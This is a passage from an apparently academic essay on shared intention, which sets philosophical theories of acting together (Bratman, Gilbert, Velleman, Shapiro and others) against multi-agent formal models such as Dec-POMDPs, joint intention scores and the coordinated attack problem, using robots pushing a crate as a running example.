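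If Searle is right, a formal model must label every intention as "I" or "we" and list the agents that "we" includes. Checking whether those agents exist and have corresponding intentions would be a separate step. A programmer could easily add the label, but it would be very hard to find in an agent that wasn't programmed with it. Because Searle treats the attitude as primitive, his account offers no guidance on what to look for.

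### Interlocking intentions and meshing subplans

Bratman thinks that ordinary individual intentions are enough for a shared intention if they have the right contents and depend on each other in the right way. He begins with the functions of a shared intention, which are to coordinate people's actions and planning and to give them a framework for bargaining. Two people who intend to cook dinner together will divide the work, avoid buying the same vegetables twice, and bargain, if they need to, over the menu. He then looks for a structure of individual intentions that would serve these functions.

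Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the current version of the structure, for two people who share an intention to travel to Boston:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they do. Bratman calls such intentions interlocking.
3. Each intends that they do so by way of subplans that mesh, and by responding to each other in ways that keep the joint trip on track.
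4. Each person's intention will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is to a large extent out in the open between them.

The first condition uses "together" in a thin sense, in which even two strangers on the same plane are travelling to Boston together. This avoids the circularity that Searle complained of, but the other conditions must then explain much of what makes the intention shared.

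Bratman includes the second condition to rule out what he calls the mafia sense of "we are going for a walk". Two people could each intend that they go for a walk, and intend to bring it about by forcing the other to come. Neither intends the walk to happen through the other's intention, so their intentions don't interlock.

Interlocking still allows some trickery. One traveller might want the other to come to New York willingly but trick them into taking the train when they had planned to drive. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011) gives a similar case in which one cook intends to deglaze a pan with water and the other secretly replaces the water with wine. Both cooks intended to cook the dinner, and it gets cooked, but one overrode the other's plan.

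Subplans mesh when it is possible to carry out all of them together. A formal model could represent each person's subplan as the set of joint courses of action it allows. The subplans then mesh if at least one feasible course of action belongs to every set. (This formulation is an illustration, not Bratman's own.) If one painter plans a house that is green all over and the other plans one that is purple all over, no course of action belongs to both sets. If the first cares only that the trim is green and the second only that the walls are purple, their subplans differ but still mesh.

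Bratman requires each person to *intend* that the subplans mesh. This excludes two painters whose plans happen to be compatible but who have no inclination to adjust them if a conflict came up. The participants don't need the same reasons for acting together. For example, legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

The demand for responsiveness applies while the participants act, as well as when they plan. Shapiro reports Bratman's contrast between ordinary joint action and "prepackaged cooperation", in which the participants follow a plan they made earlier and pay no further attention to each other. Two singers who each come in at a set time by their watches have planned the duet together, but they are not singing it together in Bratman's sense. Likewise, if the robots that agreed by radio to push side A then push without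 monitoring each other, their agreement meets Bratman's standard but their pushing does not.

Bratman's best argument for the whole structure is that it explains cooperation through norms that already apply to one person with a plan, so it needs no new kind of attitude and no group mind. A rational planner looks for means to the intended end and avoids actions inconsistent with it. If that end includes the other traveller's participation, the norms apply to that participation too. When one traveller can't manage the luggage, helping is a means to what the other intends. The 2008 version of the account lists a disposition to help as a separate condition, although Bratman derives it in the same way there.

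Bratman's account has become harder to refute as he has revised it. According to the lecture notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, he offered his conditions as both necessary and sufficient in 1992, but by 1997 he claimed only that they were sufficient. People who act together without meeting the conditions are therefore no longer a counterexample. A critic has to find people who meet every condition but don't share an intention. No successful objection has yet appeared in print, according to the notes. The weaker claim is probably part of the reason.

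A formal model of this account would be much more elaborate than a model of Tuomela and Miller's. It would need to represent intentions about what "we" do, intentions that refer to other agents' intentions, and partial plans that agents fill in over time. It would also need to represent what each agent would do if the other's plan changed. In the crate example, it would have to specify whether Robot 1 would move to side B after learning that Robot 2 could no longer reach side A, which a policy for one fixed partner doesn't specify.

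### The settling problem

In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) objects to the first of Bratman's conditions. Forming an intention means settling a question. Someone who intends that she and a friend have dinner together tonight treats whether they will as hers to settle. But if they are going to share the intention, it has to be partly up to the friend, who has the same difficulty in reverse. Velleman complained, in a passage that Shapiro quotes, that this calls for "more discretion than there is to go around". Tuomela and Miller avoid the problem because each of their participants settles only their own part, but then nobody is committed to the dinner as a whole.

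Velleman noted that existing accounts gave each participant a separate intention and did not claim that several people could form and carry out a single one. In his solution, each person commits to the joint action on the condition that the others do the same. Only the combined commitments settle whether they will act together.

Critics doubt that conditional intentions settle anything. If each of two people will act exactly when the other does, both acting satisfies the conditions, but so does neither acting. Adding more people who each wait for all the rest doesn't help, because the conditions are still met if everyone acts or no one does. Velleman saw a difficulty of this sort and worded the commitments with it in mind. Rachar (2024), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, revised the conditional account in response to several challenges, specifying the properties that conditional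 intentions need to be genuine commitments. Rachar argues that a structure of such intentions does settle a group on acting together.

Bratman keeps the intention unconditional and argues that people can intend an outcome they don't settle alone, as long as they can predict the other factors it depends on. In an example from the Encyclopedia, someone can intend to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon if they can reasonably predict sunshine. Likewise, one person can intend that she and another person have dinner if she can reasonably predict that the other person will also intend it.

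Predicting a partner's actions as one would predict the weather seems a strange way to cooperate. The Encyclopedia replies that an action can be predicted and still be voluntary. Bratman has a better reply, that the partner, unlike the weather, responds to the intention. By the fourth condition, the friend will keep intending the dinner if she does and stop if she stops. She can therefore be confident that if she continues to intend the dinner, it will happen, partly because of her intention. The friend can be equally confident, and both can be right, so each has a kind of control over the dinner that doesn't take away the other's.

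The scope of agency doesn't measure this kind of control. In an invented example, Robot 2 keeps its intention to move the crate with probability 0.95 if Robot 1 keeps its own, but with probability only 0.05 if Robot 1 gives up. The crate moves with probability 0.9 if both robots persist and never moves otherwise. Robot 1's scope is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. If Robot 2 is replaced with a machine that persists with probability 0.95 whatever Robot 1 does, Robot 1's scope is still 0.855, because the crate still can't move unless Robot 1 persists. But Robot 1's persistence raised the probability that Robot 2 would persist by 0.90, and it has no effect on the machine. A model of Bratman's account would have to represent intentions that can persist or lapse, and measure directly how much one agent's persistence depends on the other's.

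Interdependent intentions can also lapse together, so Bratman's account has the same two stable outcomes as the conditional one. He doesn't see this as a problem, because his condition concerns only whether intentions persist, not how they begin. Bratman says they may persist because the trip would be no fun alone, because each traveller needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have promised each other to go.

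### Joint commitment and the right to rebuke

For Bratman, promises are just one way to keep two intentions going. Margaret Gilbert believes that obligations between the participants are part of what acting together is. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) describes Marta and José walking to the bank. If José suddenly stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he doesn't. A bystander who sees him stop doesn't obviously have this standing. As Gilbert uses the terms, saying that Marta has this standing is the same as saying that José has an obligation to her, or that she has a right against him.

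If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have got her agreement first. Gilbert generalises this into a rule that anyone who drops out without the others' concurrence is at fault, unless the participants have some special understanding. But such understandings are common. For example, if Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along chatting for as long as it suits them both, she can stop whenever she likes.

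Gilbert explains these observations in terms of joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means roughly that their combined actions should resemble those of a single person who endorses it. They act together when each acts in light of that commitment in order to fulfil it. In the basic case, people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness for the commitment and this is common knowledge between them. They don't need an explicit agreement. In an example from *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert 2009), Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and the two exchange pleased glances and start working out the details.

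A person can drop her own decision whenever she likes, but Marta and José made their commitment together and can only undo it together. Gilbert thinks Marta has the standing to hold José to it because each of them is co-author of what both ought to do. She has argued that joint commitment may be the only source of obligations of this kind. She also counts it in the account's favour that a single clause replaces Bratman's long list.

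Bratman's main objection is that people can act together without owing each other anything. In his best-known example, which the Encyclopedia discusses, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together. The pillager can hardly be entitled to the plunderer's full effort, since the raid itself is wrong. Bratman's other examples are people who torture someone together, people whose partner coerced or deceived them into taking part, and two readers of Ayn Rand who play in a quartet after each has insisted that there are no obligations. He accepts that obligations are common in joint action but thinks they are explained by ordinary moral principles, such as the principle that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created.

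Gilbert replies that the obligations she means aren't moral ones. The plunderer owes the pillager his effort only in the sense that the pillager has the standing to demand it. Morally, the pillager shouldn't make the demand and the plunderer shouldn't comply. She holds that even people whose partners coerced them into joining have obligations of this kind.

This reply is consistent, and it captures something about how criminals talk to accomplices who let them down. But it makes the obligations harder to identify. Bratman suggests that the demands are sometimes "bluff", a term he takes from Bernard Williams, and that anyone who claims an obligation has to defend a principle that would produce it. The readers of Ayn Rand are a harder case for Gilbert than the pillagers. She can allow for an understanding that either player may leave at any time, as with Patty and Fred. But these players also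 say that neither owes the other anything even while both are still playing, and the quartet seems to go on just the same.

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, makes this point with the example of an experimental dance company. The dancers value their artistic freedom and agree that no one is obliged to turn up or to follow the choreography. They all turn up and follow it anyway. Salomone-Sehr notes that Gilbert accepts that people can agree to proceed *as if* they had no obligations, and asks what then makes the performance shared, if not the plan the dancers all follow.

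Another disagreement, more important for measurement, is over Gilbert's claim that people can have a collective goal that none of them has as a personal goal. Marta and José may have agreed to walk to the bank while each secretly plans to cut the walk short, Marta by starting a quarrel halfway and José by complaining about his knee. For Gilbert, getting to the bank is still their collective goal, but by Bratman's conditions they share no intention, since neither of them intends that they get there.

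Each account seems right about a different thing. What Marta and José intend is the better basis for predicting whether they will reach the bank, because their agreement is a poor guide to where they are heading. But if José stops walking, the agreement explains why Marta can complain, while their secret plans do not. Gilbert would add that the agreement can still motivate them, since each knows that it binds them and that neither can cancel it alone.

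If Gilbert is right, a formal model has to record who owes what to whom. As another illustration, it could include a variable for each possible commitment, which switches on when every party has openly expressed readiness and switches off only when they all release each other or the commitment is fulfilled. Such a variable can be on while no agent's policy aims at the goal, so nobody could calculate it from the intention-quotients. The best behavioural evidence for the commitment would be reactions after someone defects, such as demands, excuses and apologies from the parties but not from bystanders.

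### Weaker conditions for acting together

Pacherie (2013), in *Intentional joint agency*, objects that the standard accounts above presuppose sophisticated abilities to think about other people's minds, while young children seem to act together intentionally long before they have those abilities. She proposes a "lite" kind of shared intention. According to the lecture notes on Bratman, it is distinctive because it arises through team reasoning, in which people work out what the group should do and then do their own parts.

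Bratman's first reply is that the complicated contents may be only implicit. Someone whose conscious thought is just "we're doing this" still has them if she tends to adjust to her partner and to react with something like "oh darn it!" when she fails to. This is plausible for adults who have cooked together for years, but less helpful with small children, who would still need dispositions that track what other people intend. His second reply is that his conditions are only sufficient, so children may share intentions in a different way. This protects the account, but it then no longer explains what the children and the adults have in common.

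A model of Pacherie's version would need fewer layers of beliefs about beliefs. It would have to represent who each agent thinks is on the team, which joint plan is best for that team, and whether each agent acts because its action is part of that plan.

Shapiro instead objects that the standard accounts don't fit large organisations, because many of the people who work for a company or fight in a conscript army don't care whether the enterprise succeeds. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do what he tells them. He has Baker scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie put on the new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't care, since he gets paid either way. Baker evidently never intended that they paint the house, or he would have tried to change Charlie's mind or picked up a brush. But Shapiro thinks that if Charlie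 changes his mind and finishes the job, the two have intentionally painted the house together.

Interdependence is also harder to establish in groups of more than two. Suppose Abel, Baker and Charlie are each happy to throw a party as long as at least one of the others helps. If Abel drops out, Baker and Charlie still have each other, so their intentions don't depend on his. The three robots that pushed a crate when two were enough had the same problem, since no single robot was needed. Shapiro considers the reply that if Abel leaves, the *three* of them can no longer throw a party, so the original intention does depend on him. He grants that this might work for small groups. But most employees of a company like Microsoft have never heard of each other, and nobody's intentions can depend on those of a colleague they don't know exists. Bratman says that interdependence and interlocking are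 more complicated in larger groups, and he sets those groups aside.

Shapiro's alternative is that a group acts together when

1. there is a shared plan for the group's activity,
2. each member intentionally follows their own part of it,
3. the members resolve conflicts about the activity peacefully and openly,
4. all of this is common knowledge, and
5. the activity takes place because of the plan and because the members follow it.

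A plan is shared if someone designed it, at least in part, so that the members could carry out the activity, and if each member accepts it. Accepting it means being committed to doing one's own part and to letting the others do theirs, so Baker can accept Abel's plan without caring what the house looks like.

Managers and captains have a role in this account. Shapiro describes friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia, have trouble coordinating in storms, and appoint one of themselves captain for the next trip. The captain can make everyone's subplans mesh by giving an order, so the friends no longer have to negotiate. On Shapiro's definition, one person has authority over another in a shared activity if the first intends the second to adopt her directives as subplans, the second intends to do so, and both intentions are common knowledge. Because the sailors then respond mainly to the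 captain and less to each other, Shapiro drops the requirement of mutual responsiveness in action.

Shapiro presents Bratman's conditions as necessary, but Bratman no longer claims that they are, so he could accept that the painters share an intention without giving up any of the conditions. One could also doubt that Baker and Charlie did anything *together*, as opposed to working for the same man on the same house. Shapiro answers that Abel's plan coordinated their work and settled any conflicts between them, which is what a shared intention is supposed to do. Gilbert says that joint commitment can cover people who don't know of each other as individuals. She also doesn't require a personal goal, so Baker's indifference isn't in itself a problem for her. But Baker and Charlie each made a deal with Abel, and the story doesn't show them expressing readiness to commit themselves to each other.

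Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, try to avoid depending on any particular state of the agents' minds. They use the notion of a collective goal. As Salomone-Sehr describes it, several agents' actions have such a goal if some state, structure or situation helps to coordinate the actions in a way that makes a certain outcome likely. A shared intention could play this role, but so could other things. (This is a different notion from Gilbert's collective goal, which is a matter of commitment.)

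The account handles the crate-pushing robots fairly well. A radio agreement coordinates the first pair. If the second pair has matching settings by chance, nothing coordinates them and they have no collective goal. But if both manufacturers chose side A to comply with an industry standard for moving crates, the standard coordinates the robots, and they may well be acting jointly even though they have never communicated. Salomone-Sehr worries that the account is too permissive, since a structure can help coordinate actions by a strange, roundabout route. Butterfill and Sinigaglia might answer that their account isn't causal, so the route doesn't matter. They also leave open whether their conditions are necessary.

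Salomone-Sehr's own, more definite analysis is that people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps to explain why they *all* conform to it. A plan is a triple ⟨A, G, h⟩, where A is a set of actions, G is a set of purposes, and h represents how the actions depend on each other. The participants don't have to accept the plan or even know about it. In one example, a choreographer tricks a narcissistic dancer, who performs best alone, into believing she has the stage to herself. In another, commuters follow footprint stickers on a station floor without realising the stickers are there to prevent congestion. Salomone-Sehr counts both as shared agency but concedes that cases of ignorance are marginal.

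Many readers will feel that the commuters aren't doing anything together. Salomone-Sehr treats this as a disagreement about the word, since the phenomenon is real and common whatever its name. If the painters, the dancer and the commuters act together, they do so without a shared intention, and the intention behind the whole activity belongs to Abel, the choreographer or the station's planners. This matters for measuring intention, because an investigator who inferred a shared intention from strong coordination in such a group would blame or credit the wrong people.

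A model of these weaker accounts therefore has to represent the plan separately from the agents who carry it out, and also represent how the plan affects their behaviour. Salomone-Sehr uses an example to show why the second part is necessary. A mother plans for her two children to share the chores by each cleaning their own room, and she mentions the plan to the father first. This gives him the idea of making one child clean their room as punishment for something else, and the younger sister, who copies everything, cleans hers too. Both children do what the plan required, and the plan caused them to do it, but they aren't carrying it out. The sister would still have cleaned her room if the mother had planned for her to clean the bathroom.

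## Joint policies and what each agent can know

The single-agent measure compares what one agent did with what it could have done while everyone else's policy stayed fixed. Scoring a team requires a model in which every member chooses, and a policy that covers all of them. Computer scientists mostly use two such models, the Markov game and the Dec-POMDP. The two models differ in whether the agents are assumed to share a goal and in what each agent can observe.

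### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

A Markov game extends the multi-agent MDP of the two robots and their crate by giving each agent i its own reward, Rᵢ(s, a), when the agents take the joint action a in state s. The rewards can agree, conflict or partly overlap. In the basic version, all the agents see the whole state and act at the same time. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) uses a turn-based variant, in which each state is assigned to one agent, and only that agent acts there. This variant would suit chess, but not the fugitive and the pursuer, who choose their bridges without waiting for each other.

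In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the team has one common reward, but each agent sees only part of the situation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box, which may do better to keep pushing than to stop and communicate. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, and the model specifies how likely each combination of observations is. A local policy gives an agent's action for every possible history of its own observations, and a joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. The policies depend on the whole history because an earlier observation may still matter.

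An investigator who models a team as a Dec-POMDP assumes a common goal, because a Dec-POMDP by definition gives all the agents the same reward. That common reward therefore can't count as evidence that the agents share an aim. A Markov game doesn't require a common reward, but the investigator then has to find out what each agent's reward is.

### Scoring a joint policy

The formulas for the intention-quotient and the scope of agency carry over to a team if π stands for a joint policy. This extension is only illustrative, and nobody seems to have published a joint version. Cano Córdoba still leaves the multi-agent extension out of the 2025 thesis. The clustering method in *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents* is similar, but it groups agents by their plans and doesn't compare a team's result with the best and worst the team could have achieved.

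Suppose for now that all the agents see the whole state. If Π is the set of allowed joint policies, P_max(s) and P_min(s) are the highest and lowest chances of reaching the outcome that any joint policy in Π achieves from s. Then

- joint scope: σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)
- joint quotient: ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / σ(s)

The table compares these with the scores that Robot 1 gets by itself.

| Case | Robot 1's scope | Robot 1's quotient | Joint scope | Joint quotient |
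|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, both push A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Robot 1 pushes A, Robot 2 pushes B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Robot 1 pushes A, Robot 2 picks at random | 0 | Undefined | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Three robots push when two are enough | 0 | Undefined | 1 | 1 |

The three pushers now have full control of the outcome, because together they can either guarantee that the crate moves or leave it where it is. This also holds when they are less reliable. If each pushes with probability 0.9, each robot's scope is 0.18, but the team has a scope of 1 and a quotient of about 0.97.

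Scoring the joint policy also reduces the problem of a learning partner. When Robot 2 gradually learned to push A, Robot 1's own quotient jumped from 0 to 1. The joint scope stays at 0.9 throughout, and the joint quotient equals Robot 2's current probability of pushing A, so the score changes only as fast as the pair's behaviour does.

The joint quotient can also show that a plan is poor when the individual quotients do not. Suppose the crate moves with probability 0.9 if both robots push A, but only 0.6 if both push B. If both push B, each robot has an individual quotient of 1, because the crate would not move if either robot switched sides alone. Their joint quotient is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Control theorists call such a joint policy person-by-person optimal, because no member can improve it alone. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) point out in *Decentralized Stochastic Control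 with Partial History Sharing* that such a policy is often not the best one for the team.

However, the joint quotient doesn't distinguish agreement from coincidence, since the robots that agreed by radio and the robots with matching factory settings have the same joint policy. It also doesn't identify who was at fault when a team fails. In the second row of the table, the pair scores 0 whether Robot 2 broke down or Robot 1 ignored their plan.

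Opponents can have a joint quotient of 1 for an outcome that one of them wants to avoid. If the pursuer can always predict which bridge the fugitive will cross, the two are certain to meet. Some other joint policy would keep them apart, so their joint quotient for meeting is 1. The separate rewards in a Markov game reflect this conflict, but the joint quotient doesn't use them. A high joint quotient therefore shows that the agents' combined behaviour is close to the best way of producing the outcome, but not that they intend the outcome together, or even that each of them intends it.

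### Private information

In the single-agent measure, the state includes any information the agent could use to choose what to do. A team usually has no such state, because its members know different things.

Suppose a fair coin selects a side of the crate. The crate moves if both robots push on that side and stays put otherwise. Only Robot 1 sees the coin, and it can't send messages. Whatever policy Robot 2 follows, it picks the right side with probability 0.5, so the team's chance of moving the crate is at most 0.5. The team achieves this if Robot 1 follows the coin and Robot 2 always pushes on side A. A planner that saw the coin and controlled both robots would succeed every time. With or without such a planner, the lowest achievable chance is 0, since the robots can always push on opposite sides.

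| Yardstick | P_max | Joint scope | Joint quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-seeing planner | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best decentralised policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A team that is doing as well as it can, when compared with the all-seeing planner, gets about the same score as the driver who ignored the pedestrian. That seems wrong for a measure of intention, since Robot 2 can't act on a coin it has never seen.

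The original definitions let the investigator choose the allowed policies, so the investigator can allow only joint policies in which each agent acts on its own observations. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) imposes this kind of condition on agents without memory. Each agent's strategy must be the same in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart.

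But restricting the policies doesn't fully solve the problem, because the single-agent measure calculates P_max separately for each state. When the coin means A, the joint policy "both always push A" is certain to succeed, and it uses no information that Robot 2 lacks. The same is true of "both always push B" when the coin means B. P_max is therefore 1 in each state, even though no single decentralised policy succeeds more than half the time. Calculating P_max this way lets the investigator choose the robots' policy after seeing the coin. The investigator must instead choose one joint policy before looking and average its results over both sides of the coin.

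The yardstick also depends on what the agents could have told each other. Suppose Robot 1 can send one radio message, which arrives with probability 0.8. The best policy is then for Robot 1 to send the result of the toss and for Robot 2 to guess if it hears nothing. This succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. A team that ignores the radio still succeeds half the time, but its quotient falls from 1 to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

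This gives a team an easy way to improve its score. If the robots switch the radio off in the morning and an investigator examines only the afternoon, the message is no longer possible and the quotient is 1 again. An investigator who suspects deliberate ignorance would have to start the analysis before the robots switched the radio off.

How far decentralised teams fall short of a central planner depends on the task. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained agents to inspect and repair systems of four deteriorating components. They kept the systems small enough to compute a near-optimal policy for a central planner that sees all the inspection results. When the system needed all four components to work, the learned decentralised policies fell short of that planner by 0.3% on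 average. When one working component was enough, the average shortfall was 10.3%, and the best algorithm still fell short by 6.3%.

Redundancy made coordination harder, much as it made the three pushers harder to assess. Presumably, agents can look after their own components when all four are necessary, but have to divide up the repairs when one is enough. The agents were compared with a central planner, not with the best decentralised policy, so the shortfall combines what they couldn't know with what the algorithms failed to learn. The standard for intention should allow for the agents' limited knowledge, while the failures of learning are more like the imperfect training that the single-agent thresholds already tolerate.

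### The fictitious coordinator

The common-information approach is a systematic way to choose a joint policy without looking at anyone's private information. Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator who knows only what all the agents know. The coordinator hasn't seen the coin, so it can't tell Robot 1 which side to push. It gives each agent a prescription, a rule that turns the agent's private information into an action. Robot 1's prescription might be "push the side the coin shows", and Robot 2's might be "push A".

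Nayyar and colleagues show how a coordinator reduces the number of options to evaluate, using an example with two controllers that each see one shared bit and one private bit and choose between two actions. Each controller can be in four situations, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and the pair has 256. The coordinator considers the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, a controller has four prescriptions, so the pair has 16. The coordinator therefore has to evaluate 16 + 16 = 32 pairs of prescriptions.

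They extend the idea to problems with many steps, in which the controllers put some of their observations and actions into a shared memory and keep the rest private. The coordinator's problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker who can't see the whole state. This turns the team's problem into a single decision-maker's problem, which existing methods can address. The tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) describes the approach as suitable for a subclass of decentralised systems, including teams that share their observations after a delay.

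Nobody has to act as the coordinator, because each agent knows everything the coordinator would know. Each can work out the coordinator's choice and follow its own prescription, as long as the agents all choose the same plan when several are equally good, as A and B are in the crate example. The approach therefore doesn't imply that the team has a mind of its own.

For the joint quotient, the coordinator's belief can replace the state. Let b be the probability of each situation, given what all the agents know. The formulas stay the same, with b in place of s and with P_max and P_min ranging over decentralised joint policies. Before anyone sends a message, b gives each side of the coin a probability of 0.5, so P_max(b) is 0.5, as it should be. If both robots see the coin, b gives the side they see a probability of 1, and P_max(b) rises to 1. This construction is again for illustration. It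 works best when the agents share much of their information. If they share nothing, the coordinator learns nothing as they act and has to choose complete policies for everyone at the start.

### Computing the best and worst joint policies

Cano Córdoba reports that each model-checking call in the crosswalk study generally took less than a second. An investigator can treat a team that shares all its information as one agent that chooses joint actions, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. The problem is much harder when agents have private information.

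Bernstein and colleagues compare the models by how hard it is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. A problem is complete for a complexity class if it is among the hardest in that class.

| Model | What the agents see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent sees the whole state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
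| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | Each agent sees part of the state | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP, three or more agents | As above, but their combined observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete |

A computer can solve problems in P in time polynomial in their size. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory but may take far more time. Problems in NEXP may have exponentially long solutions that take exponential time to check. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs can exist, and that exact algorithms most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

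The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square of a grid and names a tile for it. The team receives a penalty if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same correct tiling. To always avoid the penalty, both agents need the same complete tiling in their policies, so finding a perfect joint policy means solving the whole puzzle. The grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

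The number of joint policies also gives a sense of the difficulty. With two actions and two possible observations at each of five steps, an agent has 62 possible histories and therefore 2⁶² local policies. Two such agents have 2¹²⁴ joint policies, or about 2 × 10³⁷.

These results concern rewards, not the chance of reaching an outcome, which is what the quotient measures. But *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that Dec-MDPs and Dec-POMDPs in which the team has to reach a goal are also NEXP-complete. The problem becomes easier if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and its observations don't depend on the other agents. Dec-MDPs are then NP-complete, or P-complete if there is also a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty. The crate doesn't meet the condition on actions, since it moves only if both robots push the same side.

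Even an approximate answer is hard to find in the worst case, according to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026). Particular cases may still be manageable, and *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) warns against using worst-case results to infer how hard a given benchmark is in practice. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, show that for teams with many interchangeable agents, counting how many follow each policy can make the problem tractable in the number of agents.

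Investigators of larger teams will often have only bounds on P_max. Any decentralised policy they find gives a lower bound, and the all-seeing planner gives an upper bound. If these bounds are 0.5 and 1, P_min is 0, and the team succeeds with probability 0.4, then its quotient could be from 0.4 to 0.8. Under the crosswalk study's thresholds, that range includes both "not enough evidence" and "intentional". If investigators treat the best policy they have found as optimal when it isn't, they underestimate P_max, which raises the quotient and makes the team look more purposeful than it was.

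### Beliefs about beliefs

The coordinator considers a team from outside, whereas interactive POMDPs represent the situation as one agent understands it, including its beliefs about the others. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), these beliefs can cover another agent's preferences, abilities and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent, and so on without limit. A computer can't store endlessly nested beliefs, so the framework also defines versions that stop at a fixed level.

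*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains the levels of nested reasoning for two agents, i and j. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical state. At each higher level, agent i also has beliefs about j's goal and about j's beliefs one level below. To plan, i has to predict how its actions will change j's beliefs, and to interpret j's actions, i has to work out how j plans.

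In the coin example, suppose Robot 2 acknowledges any message it receives, and each transmission arrives with probability 0.8. After sending the result, Robot 1 is 80% confident that Robot 2 knows it. If an acknowledgement arrives, Robot 1 becomes certain. If none arrives, its confidence drops to 0.16 / 0.36, or about 44%, because either transmission might have failed. After sending an acknowledgement, Robot 2 is only 80% confident that Robot 1 is certain.

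Representing beliefs in this way would correct one of the single-agent measure's unfair results. When the robots had agreed on A and a fault sent Robot 2 to B, Robot 1 got the same score as a saboteur. If the investigator calculates Robot 1's quotient using the policy that Robot 1 *believed* Robot 2 would follow, the score is 1. But the investigator must first find out what Robot 1 believed, which is no easier for beliefs about partners than for beliefs about speed limits.

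Nested models also take a lot of computation to solve. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces it by assuming that the other agent plans as if everything were visible. The time needed to solve this simplified model of the other agent grows only linearly with the number of steps and the depth of reasoning. The assumption is reasonable for agents with good sensors but would be poor for Robot 2, which can't see the coin.

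### Coordinated attack and common knowledge

Several philosophical accounts of shared intention require common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) show why the number of levels can matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own, so both know that somebody is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows somebody is muddy.

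Suppose their father now announces to both of them that at least one child is muddy, and repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they themselves are muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then realises that Bob must have seen mud on her, since otherwise he would have said yes, and Bob reasons the same way about himself. The second time, both say yes. If the father had told each child the same fact privately, they would never have worked it out.

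Messages over an unreliable channel are more like the private version. In the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formulated in 1978, two generals on separate hills can defeat the enemy in the valley only if they attack together. Neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They haven't agreed on a plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know that B received it, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on.

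Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost, so one fewer message would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, and general B would then have to join an attack without ever hearing about it.

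*Common knowledge revisited* summarises two theorems that explain the result. The first is that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. The second is that if communication isn't guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without any communication. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

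The impossibility depends on the demand for certainty. If the messenger gets through with probability 0.8 and A attacks regardless, both generals will attack with probability 0.8 and A will attack alone with probability 0.2, a risk many commanders would take. The joint quotient compares probabilities, so it can score such a team. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the absence of an earlier plan also matters. If the generals had agreed face to face to attack at dawn, they would not need a messenger.

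The result is a bigger problem for accounts of shared intention. Gilbert and Shapiro require common knowledge, so two robots that make an agreement over an unreliable radio can never strictly meet their conditions, even if every message arrives. Bratman requires only that the intentions be largely out in the open, which a few acknowledgements could plausibly achieve. The robots could also form the mutual belief that Tuomela and Miller require, by assuming that their messages arrive. Halpern and Moses describe circumstances in which agents can safely assume common knowledge they don't have, because they will never encounter anything that contradicts the assumption.

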